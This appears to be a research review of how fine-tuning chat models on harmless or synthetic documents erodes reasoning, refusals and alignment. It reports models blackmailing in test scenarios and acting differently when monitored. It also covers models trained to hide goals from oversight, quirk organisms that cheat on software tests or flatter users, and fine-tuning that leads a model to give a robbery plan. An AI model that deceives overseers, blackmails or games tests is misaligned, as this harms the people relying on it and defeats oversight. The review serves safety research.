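
After training on a billion tokens, the Instruct model had lost about half of its advantage over the untouched base model on IFEval and most of it on MMLU-Pro. Its MMLU score rose slightly, and its scores on common-sense tests hardly changed.

The two rows for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, separate competence from form. Lenient marking accepts the right number wherever it appears, while strict marking also requires the prescribed form. Before fine-tuning, the Instruct model scored the same on both. After a billion tokens of news, nearly one in five of its correct answers came in the wrong form. The base model's form suffered about as much, with the gap between its two scores growing from almost nothing to eight points. Base models have no chat training to lose, so some of this damage must come from the news text, perhaps by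 making both models less responsive to the worked examples in the prompt. The paper describes the base model's losses as minimal, which is true of most rows but not of the strict GSM8K row.

The paper's text also gives the average fall across all tests after a billion tokens as 3 points, but its table of scores gives 4.9 (from 62.9 to 58.0). Scores therefore fell more steeply after the first 100 million tokens than the text suggests, which weakens the case for interpreting the decline as elasticity. The before-and-after scores cover only one model family at one size. The team used its other Llama and Qwen models to test a repair that adds and subtracts weights.

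### What the early work on forgetting measured

A year earlier, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had trained five chat models on eight tasks in sequence for *TRACE*, with 5,000 examples of each. The tasks included summarising council meetings, completing Python code and judging the stance of Chinese social media posts. The losses were far larger than those from training on news. With full fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B-Chat fell from 43.1 to 2.1 per cent on GSM8K (the paper's abstract gives 28.8 as the starting score) and from 54.6 to 41.9 on MMLU. With LoRA, the same model kept more of its mathematical ability, scoring 24.7 per cent on GSM8K, but LoRA did the most harm to instruction-following when GPT-4 compared answers from before and after training.

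These results are a poor guide to the effects of training on documents, though they are often the first evidence a reader sees that further training ruins a chat model. The answers in TRACE's mathematics tasks were bare numbers, so the training showed the model how to answer without working anything out. The models' scores on a general reasoning test went up after training on ScienceQA, the task whose answers included explanations. Much of the collapse was therefore an effect of what the examples demonstrated.

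Later work also suggests that abilities that seem lost in this way often remain in the model. *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities* (2026) describes using LoRA to train chat models on other models' answers to everyday questions. Some then did much worse at competition mathematics, particularly on the hardest problems, even when the answers came from a stronger model. A little further training on non-mathematical answers that the model had given before the experiment usually restored most of the lost performance. Training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers, which were harder for the trained model to predict than prose, did much less damage. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model had adopted another model's style of reasoning and was bad at using it.

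Synthetic documents are also written by another model, but they don't appear in the assistant's turn and rarely contain worked solutions, so they may not cause the same problem. Recent evidence suggests that they can cause a worse one.

### Reasoning that disappears

Many current models write out a chain of thought, reasoning that comes before the answer. *Propensities Please* prompted models to hide a goal whenever they suspected oversight, then trained them on documents meant to convince them that a notice announcing a monitoring outage was genuine. To react as intended, a model had to think about whether to trust the notice. After the standard document training, however, the chain of thought often became much shorter or vanished, and the models could no longer reason about oversight.

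The researchers tried to get rid of the collapse by changing almost everything in the recipe:

- the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs;
- the rank of the LoRA adapter and the layers it modified;
- the type of document, the DOCTAG prefix and the addition of chat data.

The collapse occurred across model families and sizes, with documents unrelated to monitoring, and even when the training data consisted only of chats. It came long before the models had learned the facts. They could usually recall a fact after about a million tokens, so the collapse came well within the first million.

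This is the most direct evidence that a change in competence can be independent of content. It also shows that missing turn markers, which may explain run-on answers, can't explain the lost reasoning, because chats have turns and end-of-turn tokens. However, the paper describes the collapse only in words and doesn't give the length of the reasoning after each kind of training. Some corpora could therefore cause a worse collapse than others, even if any corpus causes one, as the paper concludes.

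The same paper shows how such damage can look like an improvement in behaviour. It tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. After document training, the model's rate of misaligned actions fell from 44 to 32 per cent in MASK, a test of honesty, and from 36 to 0 per cent in a blackmail scenario. Nothing in the documents should have made the model stop blackmailing, and the researchers thought the fall was probably a sign of damage. They trained another version with on-policy distillation, which kept it close to the original model in scenarios resembling the blackmail one, and it blackmailed in 35 per cent of runs. That supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it, because distillation could also hide a real change by pulling the model back towards its old behaviour.

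### Why benchmarks miss the damage

The models in *Propensities Please* scored about the same on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro and IFEval before and after document training. A researcher who checked only these benchmarks would have concluded that the training was harmless.

Some benchmarks can't detect this kind of damage because of how researchers score them. TRACE scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. The model wrote nothing, so forgetting how to end an answer would not have lowered its score. Even when a model writes its answer to a multiple-choice question, a single letter may be enough. This is probably why MMLU and IFEval scores mostly held up in the experiments on other models' answers, while competition mathematics scores fell.

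But GPQA and MMLU-Pro reward reasoning, and the document-trained models kept their scores on both. The collapse in reasoning seems to depend on the kind of prompt. *Propensities Please* doesn't explain why. One possibility is that developers use reinforcement learning mostly on problems with checkable answers, so the model's tendency to reason is strongest on exam questions and weaker in a sales conversation or an office dilemma. If so, these benchmarks test the model on the kind of prompt where fine-tuning is least likely to stop it from reasoning.

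Many earlier studies trained their models further after the document stage, which would have left less damage to find. According to *Propensities Please*, a little reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning, is sometimes enough to restore a model's reasoning.

Checking the answers to the experiment's own prompts is better than relying on benchmark scores. The share of answers that end properly and the length of the reasoning before each one are easy to measure, and both would have revealed problems that did not show up in the benchmark scores.

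### Damage in published model organisms

The most widely discussed evidence of broader damage is Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 note on models that other researchers had released. Some of these models came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or deferring to users. Its developers trained some of the collection on synthetic documents and then on conversations that taught the models not to confess. Arcadia Alignment compared each released model with the finished model it came from. Most did well on MMLU, but many were worse at following instructions, and none came close to its original across all the tests.

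Almost all of them also had less consistent preferences. The measure, called μ-decisiveness, comes from asking a model to choose between pairs of items and fitting a probability $P(x \succ y)$ that it prefers $x$ to $y$:

$$\text{decisiveness} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,|2P(x \succ y) - 1|\,\big]$$

A model that always makes the same choice scores 1 and one that chooses at random scores 0. A model that picks the same item 80 per cent of the time scores 0.6. Training may legitimately change which item a model prefers, but that alone wouldn't lower the score.

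The note reports that the organisms brought up their training documents without being asked about them. Those documents described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, built by a fictional institute called Nexus. When asked what had inspired the author to write an unnamed book, the flattery model credited PRISM-4's communication patterns. Among 18,584 completions from organisms based on Qwen3-14B, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these, 41 per cent of the mentions had nothing to do with the prompt, which suggests a rate of about 6 per cent across all completions. The offset that Minder and colleagues found in the activations of narrowly trained models might well show up in output this way. What a model brings up depends on the content of its documents, but training on any uniform corpus could make it bring up that material unprompted.

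In the organism that deferred to users, the share of answers with properly formed reasoning fell from 100 to 56 per cent, but this was probably an effect of the chat format rather than the documents. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained these Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat template with no thinking tags. The model could still use its reasoning well when Arcadia Alignment forced it to open a reasoning block. The damage from training without reasoning seems hard to predict. Another researcher in the same discussion had seen Qwen3-32B lose its reasoning completely after full fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, and sometimes behave oddly after LoRA. Yet two smaller Qwen3 models in *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities* kept their mathematical ability after similar LoRA training.

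A third commenter objected to the word "fried", arguing that MMLU scores had barely fallen and that a model trained to be poetic or humorous should follow precise instructions less well. This objection is fair for the character-trained models in the collection, where weaker instruction-following may be part of the intended trait, but it is less persuasive for a model that was supposed to behave normally apart from one hidden quirk.

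AuditBench's organisms were trained in two stages, so their faults can't be attributed to the documents alone. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) repeated the document stage for four of the quirks and tested the models before the second stage. The average score on several capability and tool-use tests fell from 80.7 to 75.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 78.6 to 72.7 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Decisiveness, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 65.3 to 33.4 for Qwen and from 84.8 to 41.6 for Llama. Document training alone is enough to cause much of what Arcadia Alignment saw.

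The models also became worse at telling fact from fiction, even on subjects the documents never mentioned. Nutter and colleagues asked the models whether various people, companies and products were real, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Before document training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, 3 per cent. Afterwards, it gave them 55 and 53 per cent.

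Nutter and colleagues had no neutral corpus either, but their four corpora described different quirks (concern for animals, optimism, cheating on software tests and self-promotion), and capability dropped by almost the same amount whatever the quirk. The standard deviation across the four was 1.3 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. All four corpora were machine-written text about an AI system, however, so the experiment can't show whether the drop comes from that kind of text or from documents in general.

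The confusion about fiction is harder to classify. Documents that present invented companies as real could teach a model to be credulous, which would be an effect of content, though not of the quirk. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models confused fiction with reality much less when the researchers trained the base model on the same documents and then added the resulting weight change to the finished model. Training on synthetic documents that mention only real people and companies would show how much of the confusion is due to the invented ones.

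### How the damage varies

The side effects vary widely between models, with no single pattern. After the same kind of training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, lost 11 points of decisiveness, while Qwen lost 32 and Llama lost 43. Its size or its extensive reinforcement learning might explain the smaller loss, but the result comes from one corpus and one training run. A model that resists one side effect may not resist another. Kimi K2.5 hardly ever produced gibberish, but its successor K2.6 was among the models in *Propensities Please*, which reports a consistent loss of reasoning across model families.

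Training on more text does more damage, but the damage per token is greatest early on. In the news experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.1 points on IFEval over the first 100 million tokens and another 6.7 over the next 900 million. Corpus size might also explain why Apollo saw IFEval and MMLU-Pro scores fall after training on about 20 million tokens, while *Propensities Please* reports little change after two million. The two groups also used different models and settings, so this is only a guess. The early loss of reasoning suggests that any corpus large enough to be useful will do some damage.

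There is little evidence on how the number of epochs affects the side effects. Apollo kept the budget at 20.5 million tokens and trained the model on the same documents one, three, five or seven times. Three passes often gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, but the comparison measured how well the training worked, and a setting that strengthens the intended effect could also strengthen the side effects. Nutter and colleagues retrained one Qwen organism with more epochs, higher learning rates, larger adapters and new random seeds, and their main findings held in most configurations.

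Using other learning rates didn't prevent the loss of reasoning in *Propensities Please*. The usual rate, 0.0005, was an obvious possible cause because it was about 14 times Apollo's. In Qi and colleagues' study of refusals, by contrast, a gentler start to training avoided most of the harm.

Nutter and colleagues found that the DOCTAG prefix cut the average probability that a Qwen organism gave to made-up entities being real from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, but it also weakened the quirk. In *Propensities Please*, the prefix did not preserve the model's reasoning. The two problems probably have different causes, so fixing one does not show that the other is fixed.

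Damage can also fluctuate within a single run. *Propensities Please* trained Redwood's reward-seeking model on documents and found that the difference between the model's behaviour with and without monitoring was more than 70 percentage points at some checkpoints and almost zero at others, with no sign of settling. The team therefore averaged nine checkpoints from three runs. Apollo also recommends testing at several points during training. A control model needs to be tested the same way, because a difference between two single checkpoints may mostly reflect when each run stopped.

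## Do refusals weaken when the documents are harmless?

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often weakens its refusals. The size of the effect varies enormously from one dataset to another. Almost all the evidence comes from fine-tuning on questions and answers, and it is much less certain that plain documents have the same effect.

### The original finding

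In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. The first two contain ordinary instructions and answers, and the third contains instructions about images. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

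| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. One pass through the data was enough to weaken refusals this much. Openly harmful data weakened them far more, with 100 harmful examples bringing GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 91.8 per cent. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further. Extra passes didn't always do so, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

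Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,600 harmless examples at a time. They counted refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. When they trained seven of the models with LoRA, refusals weakened in all 21 runs on Alpaca and in 18 of 21 on Dolly. The median rise in compliance was 22 points for each dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, refused to explain how to rob a bank before training on Alpaca but gave a plan after 200 steps.

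### Some harmless data do far more damage

None of these datasets contains claims about whether a model should refuse, so the loss is content-independent by the usual test. But some harmless datasets clearly do more damage than others, so the loss is not independent of content in a stronger sense.

Cao and colleagues also trained the models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. After the same number of steps on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused to help with the bank robbery. Its overall compliance was 0.7 per cent before any of this training, 0.3 to 1.4 per cent after training on either set of problems, and 34 to 59 per cent after training on general or programming instructions. A researcher who needed a harmless control for this model could therefore have found a large side effect, or little or none, depending on the dataset.

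The differences are just as large within a single dataset. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked harmless examples by their similarity to known harmful ones, based on either the model's internal activity or the weight changes each example would cause. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples and tested it with 520 harmful instructions. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was zero. With the better ranking for each dataset, it rose to 71 per cent for Alpaca and 53.3 per cent for Dolly, compared with 13 and 8.2 per cent for 100 random examples from each. The rate for the selected Alpaca examples was slightly higher than the 65.8 per cent for 100 openly harmful examples. The Alpaca examples at the bottom of one ranking gave only 3.8 per cent.

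In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers, meaning examples with an unusually strong effect on the model's weights. Their method didn't need harmful examples for comparison. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.18 before further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples barely changed the score, to 1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly. Fine-tuning on 100 outliers raised it to 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly.

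Whether an example weakens refusals seems to depend more on its form than its subject. Many of the examples He and colleagues selected were lists, bullet points or mathematics. In a first version of the outlier method, over 90 per cent of the selected examples had extremely short answers, and training on answers of fewer than four tokens severely weakened refusals. Guan and colleagues attribute this to shallow safety training, because a very short answer concentrates all the training on the opening tokens, which determine whether the model refuses. The resulting models were of little use to anyone with bad intentions, because they also answered harmful questions in a word or two.

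These selections are worst cases that a researcher is unlikely to choose by accident. The difference between instructions and exam problems is a bigger concern when designing a control, because it appeared without any selection.

But exam problems aren't a safe choice for every model either. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points, and He and colleagues found random mathematics examples more damaging than random examples from general instruction data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of models with ordinary pretraining, but barely changed it for models whose pretraining had included safety measures. That last result fits the idea that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, because a model with safer pretraining would then lose less of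 its safety.

### The same content in nine languages

To separate the effect of form from that of subject, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) held the subject constant by translating the training data in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, with Dolly as seed data, and translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small chat models on each version: Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the training data.

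For three of the models, compliance with the English requests changed as follows:

| Model | Untouched (%) | Trained in English (%) | Trained in Portuguese (%) | Trained in Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Gemma-3-4B had the largest relative rise in compliance with harmful requests. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Its compliance with harmful English requests hardly changed after training in English, and it generally became more likely to refuse them after training in another language.

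Hawkins and colleagues describe the shifts as exaggerated compliance or exaggerated refusal, depending on the model. The evidence for exaggerated compliance is stronger, because a model that refuses more harmful requests isn't refusing too much unless it also refuses harmless ones. Qwen3-0.6B did comply less with harmless requests after training, but the researchers think the model may simply have been breaking down.

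Some of the variation may also come from the experimental set-up. Reviewers judged 17 per cent of the sampled Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2 per cent for any other language. The LoRA settings were aggressive too. With gentler ones, Gemma-3-1B's compliance after English training was 44.1 per cent rather than 65.5, still well above the original model's 30.2.

The damage can also affect a language absent from the training data. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2 per cent of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9 per cent after. When the researchers replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the figure was just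 over 18 per cent. They detected no rise in English, so an English-only test would have missed the problem.

To test whether any change to the weights would have the same effect, the same study added random changes as large as those from fine-tuning. It detected no rise in flagged Korean answers. The size of the changes therefore doesn't explain the rise after fine-tuning, and their direction, which depends on the training data, matters.

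### Models that still recognise harmful requests

A model might stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. Cao and colleagues tested these explanations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. They fitted the probes to each model before fine-tuning, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions.

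At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of the harmful ones. The separation shrank a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. It fell to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in models with weakened refusals, and to 87 per cent in the rest. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, half of this separation was gone after 25 of the 200 steps.

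Chat fine-tuning acts most directly at the position where the model predicts the answer's first token, because every training example includes that prediction. Plain documents never train that position directly, so on this account they should disturb refusals less than the same amount of question-and-answer data. Applying frozen probes to a document-trained model could test this with little compute.

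### From questions and answers to documents

The bigger obstacle to applying these results to documents is that question-and-answer data give a model practice in complying. In every Alpaca example, the assistant does what the user asked. Training on 1,600 examples with no refusals could easily teach a model to refuse less, even if the subjects are harmless.

In an extreme case from the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the assistant took on the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" or carried out harmless instructions with an eager opening. Training on them raised the harmfulness rate by up to 87.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 points for Llama-2-7b-Chat. But practice in complying can't fully explain what happens with ordinary datasets, because the assistant also complies in every GSM8K example, and most of the models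 that Cao and colleagues trained on GSM8K kept refusing harmful requests.

Training on documents about gardening might weaken refusals less than training on question-and-answer data, because the documents contain no assistant and no requests. But the loss could also be larger, because document corpora usually contain millions of tokens, far more than these question-and-answer sets. To test whether the format matters, researchers could train one copy of a model on Alpaca in the usual chat format and another on the same information rewritten as articles. If only the first copy lost its refusals, the conversational form would be the cause, and we could infer little about documents from the question-and-answer results.

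Measurements of refusal after training on plain documents are much rarer. Wang and colleagues reported a small fall in HarmBench score after fine-tuning a finished model on synthetic documents, but they compared the fine-tuned model with the untouched one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of neutral documents.

Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on neutral text, a billion tokens of general Traditional Chinese. They tested the model for toxicity and truthfulness, but not for refusals.

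| Test | Chat model, untouched | Chat model, after Chinese text | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers, English prompts (%) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 20.30 |
| Toxic answers, Chinese prompts (%) | 0.22 | 5.74 | 24.80 |
| Truthfulness score, English | 44.6 | 40.2 | 39.0 |
| Truthfulness score, Chinese | 49.7 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

In English, the model lost most of its advantage over the base model in truthfulness but almost none in avoiding toxicity, so training on a billion tokens of plain text didn't erase all of its safety training. The rise in toxicity with Chinese prompts is harder to interpret, because the models before and after this training probably answered mostly in different languages. In a separate test, the original model answered 99 per cent of Chinese prompts in English, while the trained one answered 83.5 per cent in Chinese. The toxicity classifier may not be equally reliable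 in both languages. The trained model's Chinese answers were also full of repetition.

The amount of toxicity depended strongly on the training settings. With LoRA, 0.79 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts were toxic at the standard learning rate, and 7.97 per cent were toxic at ten times that rate. The model trained at the standard rate had also learned less well to answer Chinese prompts in Chinese, and did so only 29 per cent of the time.

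### An apparent counterexample

One animal welfare study seems to show that document training can leave safety intact. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents associating AI assistants with compassion for animals, and reported no deterioration on standard safety benchmarks. After 2,700 documents, the model scored 2.04 for resistance to jailbreaks, compared with 2.05 before. Its scores for power-seeking and for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, didn't change significantly either.

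However, these three comparisons used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no refusal training for the documents to damage. The result is good evidence that the compassion documents didn't teach the base model harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a finished model would have kept its refusals. The base model also scored zero on every general capability test the researchers tried, so they compared capabilities in instruction-tuned versions instead.

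The study contains most of what a proper test would need. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of the finished Instruct model on animal-welfare documents and another on urban-density documents from an otherwise identical pipeline. After further training on 5,000 ordinary questions and answers, the animal-welfare copy scored 55.7 per cent on their compassion benchmark and the urban-density copy scored 44.8 per cent. Running a jailbreak test on the Instruct model before and after training on the urban-density documents, with no question-and-answer training in between, would directly measure how machine-written text on an unrelated subject affects refusals. The researchers say that a comparison with random-content documents is still needed.

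### Lost refusals and spoiled answers

Even with the right control, a refusal test can mislead if training has made the model incoherent. Suppose an untouched model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and complies with five. After document training, it refuses 80, complies with eight and produces gibberish for 12. A test that checks only for refusal phrases would count the gibberish as compliance and find 20 successful attacks, a rise of 15 points. A judge that checks for useful harmful information would find eight, a rise of three points.

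He et al. scored the same answers by checking for refusal phrases and by using a GPT-3.5 judge. After training on one selection of 100 Alpaca examples, 95.8 per cent of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but the judge gave only 66.5 per cent the highest harmfulness score. Not all of the other answers without a refusal phrase were gibberish, and some were probably vague or only partly helpful, but counting phrases doesn't distinguish these cases. Document training makes this problem worse because it can itself cause gibberish, as Apollo found.

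Whether a person or a machine wrote the text may also affect the two measures differently. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, trained two sizes of Llama-3.1 on Dolly's questions with either human or machine-written answers. Training on either kind could remove safeguards, but the human answers also tended to lower the quality of the model's output. If documents have the same effect, a control corpus of human web text could look safer than a synthetic one only because it makes the model's answers to harmful requests less usable.

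A change in writing style can also mislead a judge. In the Tiny Aya experiment, three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model wrote them. All three found that harmful answers had become more common, but the increase they found was only 40 to 75 per cent as large as the classifier's. The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the trained model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, so Nikkumbh and colleagues suspect that it was reacting partly to the model's writing style. Document training also changes a model's writing style, and having the same judge score answers to harmless prompts is a simple check for this error.

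A model can also refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. In English, the Tiny Aya model's refusal rate fell by 5.3 points, from 71.1 per cent, but the researchers detected no increase in flagged answers.

The labels that Cao and colleagues used suit document-trained models better than a single success rate does. Their two judges sorted every answer into refusal, deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text, and agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7 per cent of the LoRA cases. But these answers stopped at 128 tokens. A document-trained model might refuse properly and then run on into unrelated text, so a test should allow longer answers and record separately how they begin and how they end.

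## Do unrelated documents change the model's persona or broader alignment?

A model that refuses less often may just be helping with whatever users ask for, without having become malicious. Broader misalignment shows up when nobody has asked for anything harmful, as when a model asked about its wishes describes a plan to dominate humanity. Training on human-written text about unrelated subjects has so far produced few coherent answers of that kind, but it has often made models so incoherent that their alignment is hard to measure. Persona measures also change after harmless training, though not always for the worse.

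### Web text chosen for its villains

Vetter and colleagues ran the fullest test, on four finished models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many thousands of features, some of which match a recognisable theme. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active in copies trained on subtly harmful advice than in copies trained on good advice, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity were less active.

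The researchers strengthened 126 candidate features, one at a time, in the well-behaved copies to find out which ones cause misalignment. About a fifth of them produced coherent but misaligned answers, which randomly chosen features almost never did. The feature with the strongest effect normally activates on attempts to turn an assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Strengthening it gave Gemma 3 a misalignment rate of 62.08 per cent, whereas training on harmful advice never raised that model's rate above 35 per cent.

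The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the harmful features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion pieces. If models first learned their misaligned personas from text like this, training on it again might bring those personas out. The study tried three versions:

- **Raw:** the web document itself, as the answer to "Tell me about this".
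- **Reformatted:** the same document after GPT-4o-mini had removed web clutter but kept the content and tone, paired with a machine-written question that it could plausibly answer.
- **Synthetic:** a new question and answer by GPT-4o-mini, which used the document only as a starting point.

All three versions put the text in the assistant's turn, and only that turn counted towards the loss. This is close to document fine-tuning, but it trains the model directly to answer users with web text, so it probably disrupts chat answers more than training on the same text as plain documents would.

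As a control, the researchers repeated the human-written and synthetic experiments with documents drawn at random from the same million. The table shows the results for 1,000 training examples at the higher of the two learning rates used in both experiments. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

| Model | Training text | Misalignment rate (%) | Incoherence rate (%) | Misaligned share of coherent answers (%) |
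|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Human, chosen | 2.29 | 73.33 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Human, random | 3.75 | 66.25 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Synthetic, chosen | 6.25 | 16.25 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Synthetic, random | 3.75 | 9.17 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human, chosen | 4.58 | 32.08 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human, random | 1.67 | 37.08 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Synthetic, chosen | 10.42 | 9.58 | 11.5 |
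| Gemma 3 27B | Synthetic, random | 3.96 | 8.75 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Human, chosen | 1.25 | 82.92 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Human, random | 2.50 | 60.00 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic, random | 6.67 | 15.42 | 7.9 |

The table shows the reformatted version of the chosen human-written text. The raw version did even worse, with answers that often looked like web pages. Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written web text does not cause coherent emergent misalignment, however it is selected. No human-written set in the study gave a misalignment rate above 4.58 per cent.

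### What a low misalignment rate can hide

In the Llama run on chosen human-written text, the misalignment rate of 1.25 per cent looks reassuring. But the model gave 240 answers, and the judge rated 199 of them as incoherent. Only 41 were coherent, and three of those were misaligned:

$$\frac{\text{misalignment rate}}{1 - \text{incoherence rate}} = \frac{3/240}{41/240} = \frac{3}{41} \approx 7.3\%$$

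For comparison, the Llama copy trained on good medical advice gave one misaligned answer among 234 coherent ones. The low rate of misaligned answers after training on web text therefore reflects damage to the model more than good behavior.

Three misaligned answers out of 41 coherent ones can't show much. If the 41 answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the misaligned share would run from about 1.5 to 20 per cent. But they aren't independent, because the test samples 30 answers to each of only eight questions, and all three misaligned answers could be responses to the same question. Nor are they a random sample of what the model would have said if it had stayed coherent. Depending on how many of the 199 incoherent answers would have been misaligned had they been coherent, the misalignment rate across all 240 could be anywhere from 1.25 to 84 per cent. A judge may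 also mark a piece of fiction as misaligned when the model has only started writing a web page instead of answering the question.

Gentler training avoids most of this problem. With 500 chosen human-written documents and a tenth of the learning rate, 4.17 per cent of Gemma 3's answers were incoherent and 0.83 per cent were misaligned (two answers, with 230 coherent answers in total). That is better evidence that the text did little harm, but the training may have been too weak to show any. At the same low learning rate, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 2.08 per cent after training on 1,000 synthetic pairs from chosen documents and 2.50 per cent after training on 1,000 human-written ones. The contrast between human and synthetic text appears only at higher learning rates, where the human-written text also makes many more answers incoherent.

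So human-written text did not make these models give coherent, villainous answers often. It may still have made them somewhat less aligned. In Gemma 2 and Llama, the share of coherent answers that were misaligned was about as large after training on random documents as on chosen ones, so any loss of alignment in those models probably didn't depend on the villains.

### Machine-written answers from random documents

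The synthetic pairs are easier to compare because they left most answers coherent. For Gemma 3, pairs from chosen documents gave a misalignment rate of 10.42 per cent and pairs from random documents gave 3.96 per cent. To combine this with other runs, Vetter and colleagues compared chosen and random documents separately for each of two models at each of two learning rates. Within comparison $k$, let $M_k$ be the number of misaligned answers after training on pairs from chosen documents and $R_k$ the number of remaining answers. Let $m_k$ and $r_k$ be the same numbers for random documents, and $N_k$ the total. The pooled odds ratio is

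$$\text{OR} = \left(\sum_{k} \frac{M_k\, r_k}{N_k}\right) \Big/ \left(\sum_{k} \frac{m_k\, R_k}{N_k}\right) \approx 2.32$$

The odds of a misaligned answer were a little over twice as high after training on pairs from chosen documents (95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio: 1.53 to 3.51). Only one of the four comparisons, Gemma 3 at the higher learning rate, was statistically significant, but all four differences were in the same direction. The researchers acknowledge that the interval is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that answers to the same question are independent and ignores variation between training runs.

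The random pairs also increased misalignment. None of the models trained on good advice had a misalignment rate above 0.42 per cent, so it seems safe to assume that the rate was near zero before fine-tuning. On that assumption, the random pairs account for almost 40 per cent of Gemma 3's rise at the higher learning rate and 60 per cent of Gemma 2's. Vetter and colleagues attribute most of the misalignment to the chosen content, which is true of Gemma 3 but not of Gemma 2 at this learning rate.

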